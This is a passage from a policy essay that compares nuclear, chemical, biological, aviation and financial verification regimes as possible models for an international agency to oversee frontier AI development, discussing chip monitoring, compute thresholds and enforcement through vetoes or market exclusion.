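North Korea let inspectors in from 1992 and told them it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The agency's samples showed that it had done so more than once. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel and new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea removed the seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors and, in January 2003, declared that it had left the treaty. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

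Detection worked well here. Laboratory chemists caught North Korea lying about a few grams of material 13 years before its first nuclear test, but other governments had no penalty they were willing to impose. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and an attack on North Korea would have exposed Seoul, South Korea's capital, to artillery fire. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea had tested missiles and then a bomb.

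The freeze did keep the plutonium plants shut for eight years. Wasil argues that an agreement on advanced AI should aim for this kind of delay, because it would be meant to gain time for research on controlling the technology. By that standard, an agreement that breaks down after a decade may have succeeded if the decade was used for that research.

### Iran and the uranium that inspectors can't find

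Both halves of the system worked in Iran, and later failed. In 2002 an opposition group revealed secret nuclear plants there. Inspectors investigated, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and years of sanctions pushed Iran into negotiations. In the resulting deal, which took effect in 2016, Iran cut back its enrichment and accepted unusually close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. The American government estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

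The deal also contained a way around the veto. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously breaking its promises, the old United Nations sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. This went some way towards what Bernard Baruch had demanded in 1946. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in 2025. Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions, but they refused to recognise it, and the mechanism could not make them apply the sanctions.

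By then the deal had mostly collapsed. In 2018 the Trump administration withdrew the United States and restored American sanctions, saying that the agreement gave Iran too much and lacked sufficient inspection. Iran then enriched uranium far beyond the agreed level and restricted the inspectors. The United States breached the deal first, so the case is as much a warning about the enforcers as about the country under inspection.

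The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), and the United States joined in. The timing doesn't prove that the finding caused the attack. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

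The agency last estimated that stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) dates the estimate to 13 June 2025 and reports that the agency can't establish the stock's present size or location. The estimated amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, and the agency's system is designed to detect the loss of one.

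A second war began on 28 February 2026. On 10 June the Board demanded access and an account of the uranium but did not take the matter to the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026). About a week later, the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. In September, Iran said that nobody could expect normal inspections in a country under continuous attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

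The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, for the first time in 20 years. The formal reason was that Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites, which Western officials suspect came from a weapons programme that ended in 2003. Iran says its programme has always been peaceful. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against, eight abstentions and one country not voting. It adds that new sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them. Murphy reported that by late November the only recent inspections had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

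In Iran, punishment reduced detection, whereas the worked example simply multiplies the two and treats more of either as better. The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but it also caused inspectors to lose track of what Iran had already enriched. Other governments will also notice that Iran's declared plants were among the targets. Soviet leaders feared in 1946 that international surveyors would find targets for American bombers, and an agency that wants to inspect data centres would have to address the same fear.

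### Did the treaty make a difference?

Countries that cheated on the treaty are easier to list than countries that would have built a bomb without it. Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because the countries that join may be the ones that never wanted a bomb. Statisticians call this a selection problem. Imagine 100 countries, ten of which want a bomb. Suppose 85 of the 90 uninterested countries and two of the ten join a treaty that has no effect. Only 2 of the 87 members (about 2%) will try to build a bomb, against 8 of the 13 non-members (62%), so the treaty will look very effective.

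*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, tests whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restrains its members or merely attracts countries that were unlikely to seek nuclear weapons anyway. Nobody can observe how much a government wants a bomb, so Fuhrmann and Lupu used countries' records of joining treaties to estimate their willingness to accept such commitments. After accounting for that willingness, they found that countries that had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

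This is better evidence than the simple comparison, though a government's treaty record is still a rough guide to its secret intentions. A dictator can sign many agreements and still want a bomb, as Saddam Hussein did. Few countries have ever tried to get nuclear weapons, so the result depends heavily on a handful of cases. It is also hard to separate the inspectors' contribution from the effect of the promise itself, or of the American alliances and threats that came with it. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, both gave up weapons work under American pressure.

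The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. But that effect is an average across many countries, most of which were far from having a bomb when they joined. An agreement on superintelligence would have to restrain the few countries closest to building it.

### Calls for an IAEA for AI

The best-known proposal came from OpenAI, one of the companies the new agency would inspect. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then three of its leaders, published a short post called *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, limit how widely developers could release them, and set how securely developers had to store them. Companies could begin by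 adopting some of these rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then put them into law. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. Each country would still decide some matters itself, such as what an AI may say.

Altman raised the idea in Abu Dhabi in June 2023, citing the IAEA as an example of the world agreeing on guardrails for a very dangerous technology. He raised it again in New Delhi in February 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI said it would support an international body led by the United States with China as a member. The IAEA is credible partly because it does not belong to any one country, whereas this arrangement would require China to trust inspectors from a body led by its main rival.

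In September 2026, Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for UN secretary-general, called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). She said the United States and China had to reach an agreement and should cooperate instead of competing. She also admitted that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem but did not commit to changing which countries hold a veto, as Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) reported.

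These proposals borrow different things from the nuclear agency. OpenAI's post describes inspectors with powers the IAEA lacks, since the IAEA doesn't decide whether a reactor may operate. A-Baki's comparison is to nuclear weapons, which the IAEA doesn't inspect in the countries the treaty allows to have them. Some of the agency's less famous work would transfer more easily, such as the emergency centre Wasil mentions, which spreads information in a nuclear crisis and helps countries ask for assistance. An AI version could do the same even before countries settle the harder disputes.

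### What inspectors would count

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because verification is practically impossible. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) gives his reasons: advanced work may be secret, the technology has a vast number of users and spreads quickly, and people can build it into many other systems. These are strong reasons not to try policing every use of AI, but weaker objections to inspecting the few places that can train a frontier model. The IAEA can similarly do its work without tracking every hospital's radioactive tracers.

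Even there, inspectors would lack a good equivalent of plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in fifty years as it is today, whereas better algorithms keep weakening any fixed limit on training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a threshold would have to fall by a factor of 32 in five years to keep covering equally capable models, as if the significant quantity of plutonium had shrunk from 8 kg to 250 g. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each change would subject previously exempt developers to inspection.

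Copying is a worse problem. The accounting equation works because material is conserved, so if somebody takes 8 kg of plutonium, the stock is 8 kg short. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and a thief can copy these without removing the originals, so an inventory would find nothing missing. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, admit that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. The usual reply is that weights are useless without chips to run them, and that running many copies takes a lot of chips. This limits what a thief can do, but a few copies of a very capable model might still do serious harm.

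Inspectors would also struggle to judge how dangerous an AI model is. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but a test that a model fails doesn't prove it lacks the ability being tested, because a better prompt or extra training may bring that ability out. An agency might therefore do better to regulate what goes into building a model than to rely on testing the finished model.

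Chips are the obvious thing to monitor, since they are easier to count and trace than data or algorithms. In a study of nuclear arms control that Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker concludes that checking an AI agreement might become no harder than the nuclear checks countries have already managed, if the checks focus on things like chips and the methods are developed in advance. But chips give off no radiation, so a hidden store of them is harder to detect than a hidden store of plutonium.

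Inspectors can count AI chips and read their serial numbers, as they do with nuclear fuel assemblies. But they would have to estimate what the chips have been computing from indirect measurements, as they do with the amount of plutonium in a solution. An agency could probably locate most large clusters of chips long before it could say with confidence what each had been doing. Proposals for tracking chips try to close that gap. Even a perfect count of declared chips would not reveal an undeclared data centre, just as inspections of Iraq's declared nuclear sites did not reveal its undeclared work. To find undeclared data centres, inspectors would need satellite images, electricity records and sales data from chip makers.

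Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than critics suggest. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds governments, which then require their companies to admit inspectors, as Japan does with its privately owned nuclear power stations. An AI treaty could work the same way. But IAEA inspectors usually visit plants built on well-understood designs, whereas inspectors at an AI company would examine unreleased products worth billions, built with methods that rivals could profit from. An AI agency would have to hire people who understood those methods and then stop them from taking what they learned to a competitor.

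Hatz finds that many researchers reject copying any one institution and would combine parts of several. Some critics also doubt that any treaty body could keep up with AI. The nuclear precedent offers some support for this doubt, since the Board took six years after the discoveries in Iraq to approve the Additional Protocol. A new AI agency would need authority to change its technical rules without every member ratifying them again.

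### Who would be inspected

The IAEA mainly inspects countries that don't have nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states open only the civilian plants they choose to offer. An AI agency that copied this model closely would inspect projects in nearly every country but not the leading American and Chinese ones, where superintelligence is most likely to appear. It might keep dangerous models from spreading to new countries, but it would do nothing about a race between the leading projects.

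OpenAI's 2023 proposal avoids this by covering any project above the threshold, including OpenAI's own. The closer nuclear precedent for inspecting the leaders is the treaties in which Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their own weapons. Under the 1987 treaty, they destroyed a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. They accepted those inspections only after four decades of the arms race. According to Hatz, Hickey concludes from the treaty that governments should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, so that later inspectors have something definite to check.

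Countries without nuclear weapons also object that the nuclear treaty is unfair. They promised permanently not to acquire the weapons, while the countries that had them promised only to negotiate on disarmament. More than half a century later, all five recognised nuclear-weapon states still have their bombs. The latest conference to review the treaty ended without a plan for disarmament, the third such failure in a row, according to Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026). Israel, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, bombed a member that has none, while North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not been attacked. A government deciding whether to sign away a powerful technology could conclude that it would be safer not to.

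Several proposals try to offer a better exchange. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", as Hatz summarises it, members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI broadly and jointly restrict supplies to countries that stay out. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would allow advanced AI to spread to a limited extent, with rules on its use and a system for sharing benefits. They accept that a club of advanced countries risks dividing the world further.

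Sharing may be easier with AI than it was with reactors. Canada couldn't give India a reactor without also giving it a source of plutonium, but a developer can let a foreign hospital use a model over the internet without handing over the weights, so the hospital learns little about how to build a rival system. However, the supplier can cut off access. A country that had given up the right to build its own models would then depend on the goodwill of a foreign company, and of the government that regulates that company, for something as basic as medical care. Such a country could reasonably ask for guaranteed access and a say in the agency's decisions.

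A country without a leading AI laboratory would have good reason to ask for inspections of the countries that have them, since it loses nothing when inspectors visit another country's laboratories. The votes of such countries could help create an agency, but they couldn't force laboratories in California or Beijing to admit its inspectors.

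## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with inspectors, one without

The nuclear treaty lets five countries keep their bombs, but the treaties on chemical and biological weapons apply the same ban to every member, including the United States, Russia and China. Both treaties deal with dual-use technology, since a pesticide plant has much of the equipment for making nerve gas and a vaccine plant could grow anthrax. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which the convention created and which has about 500 staff. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a support unit of four people in Geneva.

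### What the chemical inspectors check

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner has a permitted use for it, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas attacks, and holds a type and amount that fit that use. A poison invented tomorrow would be illegal as a weapon without any change to the treaty. Inspectors can't measure a purpose, so the convention also lists chemicals in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

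| Schedule | Examples | Ordinary uses | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none | One tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Plants usually report above 1 tonne a year and face inspection above 10 |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plastics, mining | Plants report above 30 tonnes a year and face inspection above 200 |

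Companies report to their own government every year, and the government passes the figures to the OPCW. Inspectors pick some of the plants, give a few days' notice, compare the records with the equipment and sometimes take samples. They mainly check that the plant makes what its owner declared and nothing from Schedule 1. The American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 inspections from April 1997 to June 2014. By then inspectors had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. These visits are cooperative and, like the nuclear inspections in Iraq, can miss secret plants, because governments won't declare them.

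The negotiators tried to close that gap with the challenge inspection. Any member can demand that inspectors go to any place in any other member country, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a frivolous request within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. Otherwise, an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the team to reach the country as quickly as possible. The accused government may not refuse the inspection, but it gets at least 12 hours' warning and can delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the team lands, which makes five days in all. It may also cover equipment and lock away papers unrelated to chemical weapons.

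No member has ever requested one. The OPCW has only held rehearsals, such as a trial run in the United States in 2001. During the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it knows where to look, and may face a demand for an inspection in return. It also risks the team finding nothing. Suppose a government is 60% sure that a plant makes weapons, and an inspection has a 50% chance of finding proof if it does. The team then has a 70% chance of finding nothing. If that happens, the accuser should still think there is a 43% chance that the plant makes weapons, but the accused will have a clean report to show everyone.

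Members can take milder steps before requesting a challenge inspection. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them ask the Executive Council to help clear up a suspicion, and request a special session of all members if they have no satisfactory answer after 60 days. The right to a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but 29 years of disuse have probably weakened that deterrent. A US law weakens it further by letting the president refuse a challenge inspection on grounds of national security. An AI agency would work better if its inspectors could open cases themselves, without waiting for one government to accuse another.

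### Why chemical companies supported it

Most of the large Western chemical companies backed the treaty, even though it sends foreign inspectors into their plants. In the 1980s Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, partly with equipment and ingredients from European suppliers, and a West German company helped Libya build a weapons plant at Rabta. Honest companies didn't want the public to confuse them with these suppliers. Their trade associations advised the negotiators, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. In return they got rules that protect trade secrets and exempt small quantities.

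They also had a commercial reason. Members may not sell Schedule 1 chemicals to countries outside the treaty, and since 2000 they have been barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them. Schedule 3 exports to outsiders need a certificate stating who will use the chemicals and for what. The treaty was to take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, with or without the United States. American manufacturers warned that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it came into force.

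The trade limits work without anyone having to catch a cheat. They apply to every country outside the treaty, so even a government without chemical weapons has a reason to join. Each new member strengthens that incentive by shrinking the market open to outsiders. Arias (2025), in *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*, puts the membership at 193 countries. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, which suggests that lost trade persuades governments mainly when they care little about chemical weapons.

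AI companies have a similar interest in rules that also bind their competitors. But no chemical company depended on nerve gas for its income, so the ban required only some paperwork and occasional inspections from the industry. A limit on frontier models would restrict the main product of the companies that have to accept it. The chemical precedent makes it plausible that AI companies would welcome inspectors, but it provides little evidence about whether they would accept a cap on what they can build.

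### The stockpiles

The convention gave its members ten years to destroy their weapons under inspection, but the United States took 26. After two five-year extensions, its final deadline was 30 September 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. It finished on 7 July that year, when workers in Kentucky destroyed a sarin-filled rocket, the last declared chemical weapon in the world. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes, which India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention attributes to eight countries. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, together well over nine-tenths of the total.

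The destruction of chemical weapons under the treaty is the largest disarmament that international inspectors have overseen, but it is weaker evidence for the treaty than it looks. Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1990 to destroy the bulk of theirs. Both had nuclear weapons and little use for ageing gas shells. The inspectors let each government confirm that the other was really destroying its stock. This corresponds to the more dangerous version of the worked example, where two developers prefer to be careful as long as they can trust each other.

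### Syria and Russia

In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Despite the civil war, all the declared chemicals had left the country by the following summer.

Syria's declaration was false. Inspectors kept finding traces of undeclared nerve agents, and Syria kept amending its account. Attacks with chlorine began in 2014. Chlorine is not on the treaty's schedules because cities purify water with it, so Syria could legally own any amount, but using it as a weapon was still illegal. Sarin attacks resumed in 2017. In 2020 the OPCW's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017.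 Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the organisation's staff had never before formally charged a member with using chemical weapons.

No country has a veto in the OPCW, and in 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights by the required two-thirds majority. Stricter measures needed the approval of the Security Council, where, as Wasil recounts, Russia supported Syria and the council blocked them. Russia had already used its veto in November 2017 to end a joint UN and OPCW investigation, weeks after the investigators blamed Syria for a sarin attack, so the veto protected Syria from detection as well as punishment.

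The United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites in April 2018, after an attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded a challenge inspection instead, and questions their choice of one target. An inspection might have established what went on at that site, but it would hardly have changed Syria's behaviour, because there was already plenty of evidence against Syria but no agreed way to act on it.

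Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors back in. The OPCW restored Syria's vote in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that the authorities have since destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014. The bombs had stayed hidden for more than a decade in a country that inspectors were watching closely. In November, the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation, according to Ibrahim's report for the Syrian state news agency, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026). But money for the search is uncertain, because the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical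 weapons, according to Koblentz's *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026).

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. A local woman later died from it. In August 2020 a poison from the same family nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW laboratories confirmed the identity of the poison both times, and Western governments blamed Russia, which denies it. Inspectors who measure stockpiles in tonnes will not detect the milligrams needed for an assassination.

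In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces were also using chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council and faced American sanctions, but Wasil points out that the OPCW opened no official investigation. Russia could veto any Security Council proposal to punish it. An AI agency that relied on the Security Council would have the same difficulty with the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to restrain.

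### The treaty without inspectors

President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought them unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear bombs. Governments then quickly agreed to a ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, which few of them expected to require much sacrifice. The treaty is about four pages long. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that it has 189 members and no independent body that can verify what they do. Members are supposed to send each other yearly reports on their laboratories, but many don't. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the veto applies again.

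The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it sat inside Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes founded in the early 1970s. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, a belief that inspections might have corrected.

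In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but nobody could inspect the site. The official explanation stood until President Yeltsin admitted the military's role in 1992. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, then took a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

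Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft and the whole approach behind it. It argued that the visits would not catch cheats and would expose both American defences against germ attacks and drug companies' secrets. The drug industry had lobbied for weaker inspections. Critics suspected another motive after newspapers reported in September that the United States had been running secret biological projects, including tests of a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials called the work defensive, though other governments might have disagreed.

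The technical objection was still serious. Suppose inspectors visit 2,000 declared biological plants, one of which secretly makes weapons. They raise an alarm 90% of the time at the guilty plant and 2% of the time at an innocent one, since tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines look much like tanks that grow anthrax. They would raise about 40 false alarms, and any single alarm would have only a 2% chance of being right. Chemical inspectors have an easier job, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to own sarin. If false alarms happened at only one innocent plant in 10,000 and the other numbers stayed the same, an alarm would be right about 82% of the time.

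These invented figures illustrate why routine visits do less for biology than for chemistry. They are not an argument against investigating a particular outbreak. Meselson's team did that thirteen years after the outbreak, using a map, medical evidence and weather records. The protocol would have created a right to investigate immediately, but the Bush administration rejected that right along with the visits.

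Talks resumed in earnest after a conference in December 2022 set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group's ninth session, in August 2026, made progress on a body to follow new science but left members deeply divided over controls on exports of biological materials, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The last session, with five days left to negotiate, opened in Geneva on 7 December. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged the group to agree on a report for the treaty's review conference in 2027. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, the group is discussing a path towards strengthening verification. It needs consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and inspectors are still years away at best.

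### Do the inspectors explain the difference?

Countries have destroyed 72,000 tonnes of weapons under the chemical weapons treaty, which has inspectors. The biological weapons treaty has none, and the Soviet Union, a founding member, cheated on it for two decades. Inspections are not the only possible explanation for these different results, because the two technologies differ at least as much as the treaties do. An army that wants to use nerve gas in battle needs tonnes of it, along with ingredients, shells and storage sites. Bacteria multiply, so a country can keep a vial in a freezer and grow its arsenal when it wants one, which leaves inspectors no stockpile to count. The governments' motives differed too. By the 1990s the governments in Moscow and Washington wanted to get rid of their chemical weapons, while the Soviet leaders of 1972 wanted biological ones.

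Which treaty looks more successful depends on the measure. Chemical weapons have killed many people in Syria since the treaty with inspectors took effect, while nobody has documented a large biological attack by a government since the treaty without inspectors took effect in 1975.

Comparing chemical weapons before and after 1997 is fairer, because the technology stays the same. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas but provided no inspectors. Iraq belonged to it and still gassed Iranian soldiers for years, and the Security Council imposed no penalty even after UN experts confirmed the attacks. Syria at least lost most of its stockpile and its vote in the treaty organization. That is some improvement, but the threat of American bombing did more than the inspectors to bring Syria into the treaty, and the end of the Cold War also explains part of the improvement. Inspectors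 probably helped most where cheating leaves a trace that has no innocent explanation.

### Chemistry or biology?

The case for regulating AI like chemistry depends on chips, which governments could track as they track the ingredients of mustard gas. Al Ramiah and colleagues count the Chemical Weapons Convention among the models for their "Compute Pause Button", a scheme to block training runs above a fixed amount of computing. The scheme would include a global register of chips, checks on who buys computing power, and quotas on production. It would set a threshold in FLOP, much as the convention sets one in tonnes for thiodiglycol, a mustard gas ingredient.

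A finished model is much more like a germ, because anyone who steals one copy can make more. A data centre, like a vaccine plant, gives little outward sign of whether its product is dangerous. Inspectors also threaten a developer's secrets. The drug companies had a similar fear, that a visitor could carry off a valuable strain in a tube.

Even the chemical half of the analogy weakens over time, because better algorithms make a compute limit less effective, while a limit on thiodiglycol doesn't weaken in this way. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower the compute limit whenever a model matched earlier performance with less computing. AI is creating a similar problem for chemical controls. *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, published in Modern Diplomacy, argues that the convention is based on the assumption that controlling toxic chemicals, their ingredients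 and chemical plants is enough, but AI can help design poisons that aren't on the convention's schedules, which shifts part of the risk to data and models.

The chemical comparison fits superintelligence better today, because the first such system will probably come out of a very large data centre. Once that system exists, the biological comparison fits better, so inspectors would have to act before or during training. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can change its schedules of controlled chemicals without ratifying a new treaty, and they did so in 2019 to add the Novichok agents. A similar procedure would help inspectors keep a compute limit current, but the 2019 decision came 20 months after the Salisbury attack, which is enough time for several generations of AI models.

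Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, wants governments to apply this kind of experience to AI. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. His co-author Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, had already called for binding global rules in a statement published by The Elders, a group of former leaders. She wanted these rules in place of voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries.

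Üzümcü's career supports part of the argument. While he led the OPCW, it removed Syria's declared chemicals from a war zone and won the Nobel Peace Prize, but sarin attacks later resumed in Syria during his tenure. International inspectors showed they could do dangerous technical work that both Washington and Moscow accepted. Infectious disease is a less encouraging precedent. The World Health Organization can't send a team into a country that refuses to admit one, and in early 2020 it had to wait for China's agreement before its experts could visit Wuhan.

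## Aviation and finance: certifying countries and shutting out those that fail

In aviation and banking, an international body audits governments, and each government regulates its own companies. This is less intrusive than nuclear and chemical inspection, in which inspectors visit the plants. The international body can't punish a government that fails its audit, but other countries can turn away that country's airlines, and foreign banks can make its payments slow and expensive. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) places this method between letting governments report on themselves and sending international inspectors into large data centres.

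This approach is attractive for AI because no foreign inspector would need to enter a laboratory. Punishment would not depend on the Security Council either, since each country decides whom to trade with.

### How aviation does it

In late 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency. ICAO sets minimum standards for matters such as pilot licences and aircraft maintenance, but it doesn't license anyone. Its auditors check whether each government has proper aviation laws and a regulator that enforces them. If they find that a government may be unable to oversee its airlines or airports, they can declare a "significant safety concern".

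Other governments impose the penalty. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether foreign countries meet ICAO's standards, and it can keep a failing country's airlines out of the United States. The FAA judges the government rather than the individual airline, as *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out. A careful airline therefore suffers if its home regulator is weak. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones, while American airlines could expand on the same routes. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. The downgrade gave Mexico's airlines a strong reason to want a better regulator, whereas companies usually lobby for a weaker one.

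China also recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. The United States and China therefore rely on the same standards in aviation, which is encouraging for anyone who wants them to share standards for AI.

Trager and colleagues consider the system a success because accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts must explain much of that improvement. Aviation is also an easy case for regulation, because crashes are public and an airline that has one loses its aircraft and customers, whereas a developer that rushes towards superintelligence puts most of the risk on other people.

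The system also depends on the regulators in the leading countries. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and other countries had largely relied on the American certificate. China grounded the plane two days before the United States did.

### How the financial lists work

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, the passing of criminal money through the financial system until it looks legal. It began fighting terrorist financing too after the attacks of September 2001. FATF has about 40 members and cannot make binding law. Most other countries belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow its standards, although they had little say in writing them.

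Experts from other countries carry out the reviews. They rate a country's laws on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant, and separately judge whether the laws work. A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, it usually goes on the grey list. FATF's *Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2025) describes the countries on this list as actively working with FATF to fix their deficiencies. The black list is for the worst cases. FATF has asked its members to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea. Myanmar joined them on the black list in 2022, but for Myanmar FATF called for extra scrutiny, a milder measure.

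FATF's founders did not plan any of this. According to *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020), its members could not even agree in the early years to publish a list of countries that were doing well. They blacklisted 16 places in 2000 and eight more in 2001, then abandoned the scheme, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund objected. The present system dates from 2010.

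Banks act on the lists because they fear their own regulators. The law requires them to check who their customers are and to look harder at risky ones, but it doesn't define exactly who is risky. A list from a respected body gives them an easy way to decide. A bank that ignores it may look negligent if a transfer turns out to be criminal, and regulators fined Standard Chartered $1.1 billion for breaches of money-laundering and sanctions rules. Turning away a customer from a small, poor country costs the bank very little. In the worked example's terms, FATF provides the chance of detection, *q*, and the banks impose the penalty, *F*, without anyone ordering them to.

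### Does listing change the law?

In 2001, fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. About 20 had strong laws against it in 2009, and more than 100 did some six years later. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse argues that the lists explain much of this increase. She used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live, to compare how long listed and unlisted countries went without a strong law.

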